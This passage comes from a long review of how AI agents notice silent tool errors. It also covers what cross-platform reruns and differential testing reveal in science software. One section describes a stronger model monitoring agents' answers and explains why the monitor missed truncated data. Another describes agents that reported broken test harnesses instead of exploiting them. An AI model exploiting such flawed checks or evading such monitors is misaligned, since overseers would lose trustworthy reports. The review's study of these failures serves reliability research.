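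If one tool result in a hundred were wrong, an agent with these rates would raise about 45 false alarms for every true one. The real ratio may be somewhat lower, because the judging model agreed with a human coder on only 86 percent of a sample and may have misclassified some remarks as complaints.

In Kraishan's study, reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts, whereas Yang and colleagues found that reasoning made Qwen models less likely to adopt subtle errors from any of the three tools. The two studies measured different things. Kraishan counted only what an agent wrote, so an agent that noticed a fault but didn't mention it counted as not noticing. The Qwen models' reasoning contained doubts that they didn't report, which shows that this can happen, but nobody has tested whether it explains the difference between the results.

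Newer models do not do much better on a stricter measure. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, on online shopping workflows. They replayed a recorded workflow up to a chosen point, gave the model a correct value, a plausible wrong one or an explicit failure, and then let it continue, so every model met the same error with the same history. An agent counted as noticing only if it identified the anomaly and acted on it.

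The ten models noticed 21 to 34 percent of the silent errors, with Claude Opus 4.8 noticing the most. They noticed 47 to 59 percent of the explicit failures. The main results do not include how often the models flagged correct values as wrong, so one cannot subtract a baseline as in Kraishan's study. The models completed 72 to 83 percent of tasks with correct values but only 28 to 40 percent with silent errors, although calling the original tool again would have given them the right value.

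Agents noticed 34 percent of the numbers that had moved into a neighbouring range, but only 10 percent of the categories that had become too broad or too narrow. A wrong category often looks odd only in context. For example, "blockchain" is a plausible label for a viewer's interests, but not if the viewer mostly watches local football. A mislabelled tissue sample or species could be just as hard to spot.

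### Truncated data and a monitor that could not see it

The file and database tests by Kaynar and colleagues, which produced the 32,000-dollar revenue total, show which faults lead to confident wrong answers. They ran four agents (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, in 2,100 runs. Of these runs, 45.6 percent ended in a correct answer, 37.1 percent in an honest failure and 17.3 percent in a confident wrong answer.

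Truncated or otherwise degraded results were the most dangerous, and agents gave confident wrong answers in 38.3 percent of runs with this fault. This figure is probably too low, because in 84 of those 307 runs there was nothing to degrade. When the system denied access to a file, agents admitted failure 78.1 percent of the time and asserted a wrong answer 15.3 percent of the time.

Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and varied only what the tool returned, to check that the content made the difference. Agents gave confident wrong answers after 35.2 percent of partial results, 19.8 percent of valid but empty results and 16.0 percent of explicit refusals. Other tests had similar results. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) reports that altered tool outputs lowered the success of data-analysis agents by 26 to 39 percentage points, and in *AgentCheck* (2026) every agent did worst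 on silent data faults.

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor to catch wrong answers. Once an error had appeared, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, followed the agent's work and could send it advice. At the end, ordinary code checked whether the main figures in the answer appeared in any tool's output, and recalculated totals and averages from the rows the agent had retrieved. If these checks found no problem, the stronger model checked whether the agent had answered the right question. If the answer failed any of these checks, the agent could revise it once.

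With the monitor, which checks figures in code, correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. An earlier version asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones.

On degraded results, though, the monitor lowered the rate only from 38.3 to 32.1 percent. It never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs because there was no error message. The final checks could not help much either, since a total calculated from half the rows is consistent with that half. The monitor would have needed information from outside the faulty result, such as an independent count of the table's rows, to discover that rows were missing.

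### Wrong results in scientific work

Rawat and Flek's study of CMBAgent involved much more science than these tests, but the errors it examined arose in the agent's own analyses and were not planted. Besides the calculations with CAMB, the agent attempted four research problems, five times each, in a mode where it plans and reviews its own steps.

In one problem, the agent had to estimate the mass of the dark matter around the galaxy NGC 3198 and how strongly it concentrates towards the centre. The masses from the five trials differed by a factor of nearly a thousand, and none was close to the published value. Two trials gave an implausibly low concentration, and a third gave one at the upper limit of the permitted range. An astronomer would take such values as a sign that the fit had failed. The agent noted the elongated shape of the probability contours in one trial, but it did not attach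 a caveat to its estimates in any of them.

In another problem, the agent estimated where the relation between the masses and radii of exoplanets changes slope. Its estimates differed between trials, but it again reported them without caveats.

One of Rawat and Flek's criticisms of the agent is unfair. They say it departed from the task by estimating the Hubble constant, the present expansion rate of the universe, from supernova data that cannot determine it on their own. But in the prompt in their appendix, they asked for a fit with "two free parameters", one of which is the Hubble constant. The agent should still have pointed out that the data could not support the estimate.

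Larger collections of failures suggest that recognising a problem is only part of the difficulty. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific workflows, describes agents that continue along an invalid path instead of returning to the decision that caused it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In a third of them, an agent detected the fault but the team did not fix it. Because the sample contains only failed runs, it is unlikely to include successful repairs.

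In ordinary use, people still find many of the faults. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents in one agent system over eight weeks. The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and people discovered about 70 percent of them by looking at the output.

### Does it help to tell an agent to check?

The evidence on verification prompts appears to conflict. Yang and colleagues reduced agents' adoption of wrong results by instructing them to verify doubtful ones. Kraishan added a line asking the agent to check each result, and it made no difference. The two experiments differ in almost every respect, and three others help explain the conflicting findings.

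| Source | Instruction | Task | Models | Effect on silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | One arithmetic problem | Five models available in 2024 | Accuracy rose from 46 to 81% for GPT-3.5 and from 86 to 89% for GPT-4 |
| Yang and colleagues | Verify conflicting results through further tool use | One question or calculation | Six models, including GPT-5.4-mini | Adoption fell from 40.2 to 30.4% for code and from 75.4 to 70.0% for search |
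| Kraishan | After each call, briefly check whether the result is what you expected | Several steps | Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without reasoning | Noticing went from 60.6 to 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report missing data and never invent a value | Several steps | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Confident wrong answers on degraded results went from 38 to 40% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Treat every result as possibly unreliable and consider verifying it before use | Several steps | Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 | Noticing rose, but task success rose only modestly |

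The successful instructions included either a warning that a tool might be wrong or directions for handling a conflict. Kraishan only asked the agent whether the result was as expected, and an agent with no particular expectation can truthfully answer yes. The standard prompt in that experiment also included an instruction to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, which may have encouraged the agent to carry on.

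How the agents could check a result depended on the task. The models in Yang and colleagues' arithmetic test could solve 85 percent of the problems on average without a tool, so they usually had their own answer to compare with the tool's. An agent in a simulated trading account cannot work out a share price. It can only notice that the price conflicts with something earlier in the conversation, and it must do so while pursuing a plan. Kraishan suggests that the warning worked for Sun and colleagues because their models only had to judge one answer, without pursuing a plan at the same time.

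The outcomes also differ, since adoption concerns the agent's final answer and noticing concerns what it says before then. An instruction could reduce adoption without helping agents notice more errors, by persuading them to act on doubts they already had. Conversely, Claude Opus 4.8 noticed more errors when given Zhang and colleagues' instruction but completed no more tasks.

Finally, Kraishan's test of the extra line was small, covering one pair of models and at most 96 silent faults with the line and 96 without. By a rough calculation, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so the test could have missed a 10-point improvement like the one in Yang and colleagues' code test. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other. An instruction to verify probably helps when the agent has something to check against, but even then the six models in the code test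 still adopted three in ten of the wrong numbers.

Telling models to distrust their tools can also reduce accuracy when the tools are right. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare results with their prior knowledge, adoption of wrong search results fell further, to 67.6 percent, but accuracy with correct search results dropped from 94.2 to 90.9 percent. *ToolFailBench* tests whether models ignore correct results, using values that a model would not guess. The best of the 19 models tested used its tools properly on 86 percent of tasks. An instruction to doubt every surprising value could easily lower that score.

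### Agents that reported faults

Agents sometimes find faults that nobody asked them to look for. The best examples come from *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026), a report on a system whose agents search for better solutions to open problems in fields such as quantum information and chip design. Most of the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each had up to an hour, a place to run its own code, and test programs that Ganesan prepared.

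Several agents reported mistakes in this material instead of exploiting them. Two found that a test program crashed because it still contained unfilled placeholders. Another noticed that two supposedly different benchmark files were byte-for-byte identical. A fourth found that one of the supplied methods produced invalid numbers at a point in the best known solution, and documented a fix. Ganesan notes that *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had reported similar behaviour.

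Agents assigned to check work also caught errors. One audited a task in which another agent had cited 215 as the record size for a type of error-correcting code. The auditor found a public code of size 223 and confirmed that it was valid. Without the audit, the system could have rediscovered a known code and announced it as a new record. A separate reviewer caught a 1,000-day error in the reference date for a possible planet.

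In the same project, an agent accidentally reversed the scoring in a search for smaller sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record of 180 scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The auditing agent read the scale as its author had intended and calculated 0.545 for the record. The agent that wrote the final report saw that the two scores disagreed but did not find out why. The search never produced a valid network of 179, but if it had, the system would have discarded it as a step backwards.

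These are anecdotes, and nobody counted the faults that the agents missed. Unlike the agents in most of the corruption experiments, these agents could read the code of many of their tools and had time to run their own tests, which gave them far more evidence than an agent has when it sees only a tool's output.

But access to more material does not guarantee a diagnosis. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave Claude Fable 5 the logs of a research agent's failed runs and asked it to improve the software around that agent. Claude made sweeping changes, gave too much weight to a single example, and left the fundamental problems in place.

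### The strongest current models

Most of the models in these experiments are small or already out of date, but Yang and colleagues repeated part of their search test with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four adopted about half of the plausible false answers, and false results overrode 33 to 40 percent of the answers the models had given correctly without searching. These results are better than the average for the original 14 models, though they come from a smaller set of questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a case in which a tool's verdict hid a spatial impossibility, and none of the eleven models tested challenged the verdict.

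For the GPT-6 and Claude Fable models, the closest evidence seems to come from tests of related abilities. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, with error messages, some of which recommended a wrong next step. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting tools to agents.) As the title indicates, greater capability did not protect the agents. But the tools reported these errors explicitly, and the difficulty lay in the advice that came with them.

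*Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark of office questions, includes one question whose sources give conflicting amounts. Claude Fable 5.1 answered it correctly in all six of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in one of six, and the other models in none. At least one current model can therefore resolve a disagreement that weaker models get wrong, although a single question is weak evidence. The agents in that test also had the conflicting amounts. After a silent fault, an agent often has only one value and must obtain a second before it can notice a disagreement.

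## What does rerunning an analysis on another platform reveal?

The easiest way to get a second value is a cross-platform rerun, which changes the hardware or system software but keeps the source code, data and settings the same. If the results differ by more than they should, something in the changed layers affects the answer, and the agent can start looking there.

Rerunning an analysis on an identical laptop tests little besides the chip. Rerunning it inside the same *container* (a package that bundles a program with its libraries) tests little more, because containers are designed to make a program behave the same on every platform.

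### The Willoughby–Hoye scripts

In 2019, chemists at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa were working out the structures of the leptazolines, compounds they had isolated from cyanobacteria. Each compound had eight possible three-dimensional arrangements that were hard to tell apart. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) gives a *chemical shift* for each atom, a number in parts per million (ppm) that depends on the atom's surroundings. Chemists calculate the shifts for each candidate structure and look for the candidate whose shifts best match the measurements.

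The group used the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, Python code from a 2014 protocol by Patrick Willoughby, Matthew Jansma and Thomas Hoye. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, called conformers, and the low-energy ones are more common. The scripts therefore calculate a weighted average of the conformers' shifts:

δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(−Gᵢ/RT) / Σⱼ exp(−Gⱼ/RT),

where δᵢ is the shift of conformer *i*, Gᵢ is its free energy, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. The energies and the shifts come from two sets of files. The scripts listed both sets with `glob`, a Python function that finds files by name pattern, and relied on the two lists being in the same order. But `glob` returns files in whatever order the operating system supplies them. On some systems the orders differed, and the scripts gave one conformer's shift the weight of another.

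Suppose one conformer makes up 90 percent of a sample and has a shift of 60 ppm, and another makes up the other 10 percent, at 64 ppm. The correct average is 60.4 ppm. Swapping the energies changes it to 63.6 ppm, which is still an ordinary shift.

Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues (2019) reported the fault in their paper on the leptazolines. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the value that they obtained on each system:

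| Operating system | Calculated shift (ppm) |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 (correct) |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 | 172.4 |

The largest error was 0.8 ppm, within the usual inaccuracy of such calculations, so nobody would have questioned the value by itself. Chemistry World notes that the error could be much larger for other molecules, because the scripts can mismatch any two conformers.

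The discovery was partly luck. According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors In More Than 100 Published Studies*, a graduate student, Yuheng Luo, was checking the group's results and could not reproduce the shifts his colleagues had calculated. The students then ran the code on their own computers and saw that the answer depended on the operating system. If Luo had used Windows 10 and his colleagues Mavericks, the values would have matched and the fault would have stayed hidden.

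Other researchers had cited the 2014 protocol in 158 studies by then, and Philip Williams, who led the leptazoline work, told Computing that the fault may have affected 150 to 160 studies. That range is better read as an upper limit, because one chemist who had cited the protocol told Vice that his group had not used the faulty script. The true number is hard to establish because papers rarely state which operating system their authors used. In *The Risks of Automation*, Marcarino, Zanardi and Sarotti (2020) examined how such mismatched energies affect the assignment of structures and questioned how far chemists should automate this work.

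Willoughby said that the operating system had handled the sorting properly when he wrote the scripts. The fault appeared only on other systems. A public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2019-17514* (2019), attributes the problem partly to Python's documentation, which before 2016 was potentially misleading about whether `glob` sorts its results, but states that Python itself had no bug.

ChemistryViews reports that the Hawaiʻi group's corrected scripts sort the files and warn the user of possible problems. Sorting alone would not be enough, because one missing file would shift every later pair by one place. A programmer in a Python forum thread on the Vice article suggested deriving each partner file's name from the first file's name and stopping if the partner does not exist.

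### Why correct programs also disagree

The Willoughby–Hoye scripts contained a mistake, but platforms can disagree even if every layer works as designed. The usual reason is rounding, as with the sum 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3. *Single precision*, a common number format, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100 million, it can store only multiples of 8, so 100,000,001 becomes 100,000,000. Reordering can then change far more than the last digit:

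(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Both lines follow the rules of computer arithmetic exactly, but the first loses the 1 before the subtraction, while the second cancels the large numbers first and keeps the 1.

Platforms differ in how they order such operations. A processor that adds eight numbers at a time groups a long sum differently from one that adds four. A graphics processor may split the sum among thousands of threads and combine the parts in whatever order they finish, so the result can change from run to run on one machine. Many processors can compute a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Functions such as the exponential and cosine come from a mathematical library, whose developers sometimes change the approximations it uses.

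### The same brain on two computers

These small differences can grow in brain-imaging software. In *Reproducibility of neuroimaging analyses across operating systems*, Glatard, Lewis and colleagues (2015) ran identical copies of FSL, a standard package, on two Linux clusters. One cluster had a 2006 version of a mathematical library and the other had a 2013 version.

The team also logged the programs' calls to the library. In one run, the first difference appeared after about 1.5 million calls. Given the same input, the two versions of the exponential function returned values that differed by the smallest step single precision allows, about 0.0000005 in a result near 4.67. How such a difference affected the final result depended on the analysis. The table gives the overlap between two outlines A and B as the *Dice coefficient*, 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|), which is 1 for identical outlines and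 0 for outlines that do not overlap.

| Analysis | People scanned | Difference between the two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Removing tissue outside the brain | 150 | None |
| Classifying tissue in the cortex | 150 | Every scan differed, but the average overlap was 0.9997 |
| Outlining 15 deep brain structures | 150 | 87% of the outlines differed; most overlaps were above 0.9, but the lowest was 0.59 |
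| Finding patterns of activity at rest | 37 | Results differed for 12 people |

If two outlines are the same size, an overlap of 0.59 means 41 percent of each lies outside the other. The lowest values came mainly from small structures such as the amygdala.

Glatard and colleagues suggest how a change in the last digit could do this. The program that outlines deep structures rounds a number up or down to decide how many times some of its loops run. If one system computes 4.000000 and the other 3.999999, rounding down gives 4 and 3, so one system runs the loop an extra time. In the logged run, the two systems' first 43 million calls were identical. The calls then began to differ, and within another million the systems were no longer running the same sequence of functions. In the activity analysis, the two systems' corrections for head movement differed by less than a hundred-thousandth of a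 millimetre in position, but a later step, which adjusts image brightness, greatly amplified the difference.

An earlier study, *The Effects of FreeSurfer Version, Workstation Type, and Macintosh Operating System Version* (Gronenschild, Habets and colleagues, 2012), measured brain volumes and the thickness of the cortex in 30 scans. Reruns on the same machine gave identical results, even with eight analyses running at once. Moving from Macintosh operating system 10.5 to 10.6 changed the volumes of brain regions by 3 to 4 percent on average. Moving from either of two older versions of FreeSurfer to version 5.0.0 changed them by almost 9 percent, and by up to 64 percent for one small structure. The team points out that these differences are similar in size to the effects researchers look for in studies of neurodegenerative disease.

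Changing the operating system would barely affect an average over many patients, although it could affect a single patient's measurement more. Some volumes went up and others down, and the average change was within 0.3 percent of zero. After correction for the number of tests, no volume differed significantly between the two operating systems, and at most two of the 68 thickness measurements did.

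Gronenschild and colleagues also compared Macintosh computers with a Hewlett-Packard workstation, but the two differed in hardware, operating system and FreeSurfer build (32-bit or 64-bit), so the comparison alone cannot show which of these mattered. Several Mac models with different processors gave identical results under the same operating system, which suggests that the processor did not cause the difference. Glatard and colleagues think the system libraries were the most likely cause.

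The two studies found measurements that depend on the seventh digit of an intermediate result, but neither caught a wrong formula. Researchers should not base conclusions on measurements this sensitive, whichever computer produced them.

### How much disagreement is too much?

An agent that requires identical digits from both platforms will constantly raise false alarms, and one that picks a round tolerance such as 1 percent has no reason to think it is the right one. Climate modellers have a better method. The Community Earth System Model (CESM) runs at many computing centres, and its users need to know whether the model still simulates the same climate on a new machine. They cannot compare the runs day by day because weather is chaotic, and a difference in the last digit leads to entirely different weather within weeks.

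In *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015) instead measured how much the model varies when nothing important has changed. On a trusted machine, they ran 151 one-year simulations that differed only in their starting temperatures, by around a hundred-trillionth of a degree. They averaged 120 variables, such as cloud cover and wind, over the globe and the year. Because many of these variables rise and fall together, they used principal component analysis to convert them into 50 uncorrelated scores. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of each score across the 151 simulations.

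A new platform runs the model three times. A score fails in a run if it lies more than two standard deviations from its mean, and the platform fails if at least three scores each fail in at least two runs. The rule is meant to limit false alarms. About 4.6 percent of normally distributed values lie more than two standard deviations from their mean, so two or three of the 50 scores will fail in a typical run even on a good platform. The same three scores rarely fail twice by chance, and Baker and colleagues put the rate of false alarms at about 0.5 percent.

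The test works well only if its ensemble covers the variation that users should accept. Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2016) found that tiny changes in the starting temperature did not capture all of this variation, and they proposed adding runs from different compilers. Global averages can also hide an error that warms one region and cools another. Because the trusted machine's results are the standard for what is normal, the test will miss any fault that both machines share.

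An agent can use the same idea on a smaller scale by running its analysis 20 or 30 times with the inputs altered in their last digit. The spread of the results is a reasonable first tolerance. For the Willoughby–Hoye scripts, the spread would have been far below 0.1 ppm, so the gap between 173.2 and 172.4 would have clearly exceeded it. For some of the deep brain structures, the spread might be so wide that almost any two results would agree within it, and the agent should then report that the result is unstable.

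### Processors that miscalculate

A rerun on a second computer with exactly the same software tests the hardware. Dixit and colleagues at Meta described the need for this in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021). Files were going missing from a data-processing system, and engineers traced the loss to one core of one processor. When calculating the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, that core returned 0 instead of 156, although its result for the power of 52 was correct. The software used such calculations to work out file sizes, so it treated some files as empty and skipped them.

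In the same year, Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported, in *Cores that don't count*, a core that made a consistent mistake in encryption. The core could decrypt its own messages correctly because the mistakes in encryption and decryption cancelled, but every other machine decrypted them to gibberish. A test that encrypted and then decrypted a message would have passed every time it was run on that core.

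Recent work concentrates on AI training, where thousands of chips run for weeks. Meta attributed six interruptions in a 54-day stretch of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while it trained Gemini. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) cite both figures in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after failed tests, and paired each with a healthy machine that trained the same model on the same data. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, and the healthy machines all gave identical results. The tolerance could therefore be zero, because any difference came from the hardware.

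The defective machines varied widely. In one test, which compared the outputs of individual parts of the network, the worst machine got almost 3 percent of the values in one type of calculation wrong, while three machines made no errors. Those three also deviated in a second test, which compared whole training steps, though one deviated by a negligible amount. A machine that passes one rerun may therefore still be defective. Some of the 15 were healthy at first and began to fail after use in training.

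A researcher watching only the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) could easily have missed the damage. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch, the loss on the faulty machines stayed close to that on the healthy ones, while the models' weights drifted apart. In fine-tuning, some machines produced sudden jumps in the loss, which in some cases ruined the model. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that faults in the calculation of queries and keys, which determine how strongly a language model relates one word to another, did more lasting damage than faults elsewhere that caused a larger jump in the loss.

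Error-correcting codes, the standard protection for computer memory, detect when a stored number has changed, but they miss processor miscalculations because the wrong number is stored correctly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) traces such errors to ageing parts, manufacturing defects and radiation. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) focuses on permanent defects that show up only intermittently, whose small errors can build up over billions of updates. *TrainSDC* lists defences that include watching overall training signals, checking selected calculations and running everything twice. Running everything twice is the most complete form of cross-platform rerun, but it doubles the computation.

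### Three bugs in Anthropic's servers

The language model that drives an agent is itself software running on particular hardware. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic attributed the problem to three overlapping bugs.

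The first fault sent some requests to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reports that it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. The second was a wrong setting on TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code.

The third involved the compiler for the TPUs. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and the server then picks from the most probable ones. To save time, the TPU servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. On 25 August, Anthropic deployed code to improve token selection that triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, which could make the approximate method return the wrong tokens. The bug affected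 Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic suspected that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce it there. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

Comparing chips could have pointed to the compiler, because a bug in the TPU compiler does not affect the other two kinds of chip. But Claude's answers vary by design, so one strange answer on a TPU and one normal answer on a graphics processor would have been weak evidence. Engineers would have had to compare error rates over many requests. Even those rates were hard to interpret, because three bugs were active at once, each causing "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates".

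Because of the routing bug, an agent that uses a hosted service can send the same request twice and reach two differently configured servers without knowing it. Since the agent cannot hold the platform fixed, it cannot attribute a difference in results to the platform.

### A procedure for an agent

These cases suggest an order of work for an agent that controls its own computing environment.

1. Choose the quantity to compare and fix the tolerance before looking at a second result. An agent that sets it afterwards can always find one that lets the result pass. Small changes to the inputs, as in the CESM test, give a starting figure.
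2. Repeat the analysis on the same machine with the same random seed. If the results differ, look for uncontrolled randomness, threads that finish in varying order or an unreliable chip. In the activity analysis by Glatard and colleagues, different random seeds changed the results about as much as different operating systems did, so a comparison that left the seed free would have been hard to interpret.
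3. Move to another machine of the same type with identical software. If step 2 gave identical results, the tolerance here should be zero, and a difference points to defective hardware.
4. Change one remaining layer at a time: first the operating system, for example, then the mathematical library, the compiler and the type of processor. Keep a record of each environment. If a layer cannot change alone, as with the Hewlett-Packard workstation, treat the cause as unknown.
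5. If a difference exceeds the tolerance, compare the intermediate files and find the first step at which they diverge. Glatard and colleagues traced the differences in their activity analysis to motion correction in this way, with far less effort than logging millions of library calls.

Computing time limits how much an agent can rerun. When Gronenschild and colleagues tested FreeSurfer, it could take 20 to 30 hours to process one brain, so rerunning a few scans on each platform is more realistic than rerunning a whole study. An agent could detect the Willoughby–Hoye fault in much less time by testing one molecule on two suitable operating systems.

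An agent also cannot tell from a mismatch alone which result is right. Three of the four values that the Hawaiʻi group might have compared differed from one another, and choosing the most common value would have worked only because two of the four systems happened to sort the files. The group identified the right result by finding the cause of the mismatch in the code.

### Errors that every platform repeats

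An error in a formula gives the same wrong answer on every platform. The program that swapped pairs of reflections in Geoffrey Chang's laboratory would have reversed the sign on any computer, and the CAMB calculations would have lacked the same factor. The same is true of a fault on a remote server. If the 1,000-record limit on Electron Microscopy Data Bank queries is in the database's API, an agent will get 1,000 records from every machine it uses.

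Agreement between platforms is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement. It makes a fault in the changed layers less likely if the test inputs would have triggered it, but it doesn't test the source code. To do that, an agent has to change the program itself.

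## What does comparing two programs on the same input reveal?

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs, so it can expose a wrong formula in one of them. It works only if the other program does not contain the same mistake.

### How differential testing works

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital used this method to test compilers for the programming language C. Davis and Weyuker had already discussed it as a way to test "non-testable" programs, according to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019). The method suits compilers well because several companies write them for the same language, and a valid program should print the same output whichever compiler translated it. Nobody has to know the correct output in advance, so a computer can generate millions of tests.

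An agent that applies the method to scientific software would go through these steps:

1. Choose programs that should agree, and match their settings. Two sound cosmology programs will disagree if only one of them includes the customary multiplier that tripped up CMBAgent.
2. Generate inputs that reach deep into the programs. A compiler rejects a random string of characters almost at once, so that test exercises very little of its code. McKeeman's team worked through seven levels of input, from random characters to valid programs that resemble real ones. For a simulator, the equivalent is to draw parameters from the whole range that is physically possible.
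3. Run the programs and compare their outputs within a tolerance. McKeeman's team had the test programs print only a few significant digits of each decimal number, so that rounding would not cause a mismatch.
4. Discard differences that the specification allows. The C standard leaves the result of some operations open, such as shifting a number by more binary digits than it has, and two correct compilers may then disagree. When outputs differed, the team's software ran the test again with a check around each arithmetic operation, and dropped the test if it broke the rules.
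5. Shrink the input. The software tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as deleting a statement or changing a constant to 1, and kept each one that left the problem in place. A test of 500 to 600 lines typically shrank to a few lines, sometimes after more than 10,000 compilations.
6. Compare the programs' intermediate values on this small input to find where they diverge, as in a cross-platform rerun.

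In one shortened test, a compiler treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false, although C counts every number except zero as true. In another, a different compiler gave a wrong answer for `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which means "divide x by itself unless x is zero, in which case use 1".

The tests exposed new compiler bugs every day. Most were in the compilers that Digital used for comparison, but a significant number were in Digital's own. Its developers did not always welcome the results, and a typical response was "Nobody would do that." This objection is partly valid in science too. Two programs may disagree only at a temperature that no experiment reaches, so an agent with limited time should start with the inputs that its own study uses.

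### The record on compilers and neural-network libraries

Csmith, a University of Utah tool that generates random C programs, has the best-known record of finding bugs this way. By 2011 its developers had reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested had silently produced wrong instructions for at least one valid program.

CRADLE brought the method to the libraries that run neural networks. It used Keras to run the same network on three underlying libraries: TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano. *Machine Learning Testing* reports that CRADLE found 104 distinct inconsistencies and 12 bugs using 30 trained networks and 11 datasets. Several tools have followed. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) describes Audee, which builds on CRADLE. *Muffin* (2022) points out that CRADLE needs ready-made networks and compares only their predictions, so it cannot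 find faults in training. The Muffin tool generates its own networks and compares training as well. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (2026) describes Centaur, which tests the functions of PyTorch and TensorFlow.

| Tool | Comparison | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| CRADLE | Predictions of the same network on three libraries | 12 |
| Audee | An extension of CRADLE that also looks for crashes and invalid numbers | 26 |
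| Muffin | Generated networks, during training as well as prediction | 39 |
| Centaur | The same function on an ordinary processor and a graphics processor | 26, of which developers confirmed 18 |

These counts show that libraries used by many thousands of researchers contained faults that a comparison could find. The counts can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools tested different libraries in different years. They also include crashes, which are noticeable without a second program.

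Some differences were harmless. Developers rejected one of Centaur's reports because they expected rounding differences between the two processors, which used different numerical libraries.

### Nine seismic packages

Hatton ran one of the largest comparisons of scientific programs in the early 1990s. Such studies are rare because scientists tend to swap code instead of writing their own versions, as Hatton (1997) complains in *The T-Experiments*. Oil exploration was an exception. Geologists search for oil and gas by recording sound waves that rock layers reflect. The companies that process these recordings kept their software secret from one another, so they had written separate programs for the same published mathematics.

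The experiment compared nine packages, each with about 750,000 lines of code, of which it used perhaps 150,000. All nine processed the same recordings from a survey at sea. A 46-page document specified the order of the steps and the value of every setting, and Hatton checked carefully that each company had followed it. The experiment compared the data after each of the 14 published algorithms in the main sequence. Another 20 algorithms, which differed somewhat between companies, branched off the main sequence and processed only part of the data.

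The first step only read the data from tape and converted the number format. After it, the packages agreed to within about 0.001 percent, the best that single precision allowed, except where two packages had subtle errors, which their developers later confirmed. This agreement showed that the comparison software worked.

After that, the packages' outputs diverged. In many places, one package's recording was one or two time steps ahead of another's, a typical result of counting from 1 instead of 0. Hatton removed these shifts before measuring the remaining differences, since they would have exaggerated the disagreement. Agreement still fell from six significant figures at the start to one at the end.

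Hatton and Roberts had earlier reported that the difference between the packages grew by about 1 percent for every 4,000 lines of code, in an account whose abstract appears in It Will Never Work in Theory's *How Reliable is Scientific Software?* (2021). The two descriptions are consistent. An algorithm took about 5,000 lines on average, so 14 algorithms would take 70,000 lines, and at that rate the packages would differ by roughly 17 percent.

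Hatton rejected other explanations and blamed faults in the software. The time shifts are the clearest evidence, because rounding cannot move a whole recording by one step. The cause of the remaining drift is harder to judge, because seismic processing includes large systems of equations that can magnify tiny differences, much as the brain-imaging software did. Repeated runs with slightly altered inputs, as in the CESM test, could measure this effect. Hatton and Roberts also found that the disagreement was not random, which is hard to explain by rounding alone.

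The experiment could not show which package was best, because the nine packages gave different answers and there was no correct answer to check them against. But the comparisons after each step showed where the packages began to differ, so the companies knew where to start looking for faults. If Hatton had compared only the final images, each developer would have had to search the whole sequence.

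### Fifteen programs for the same crystals

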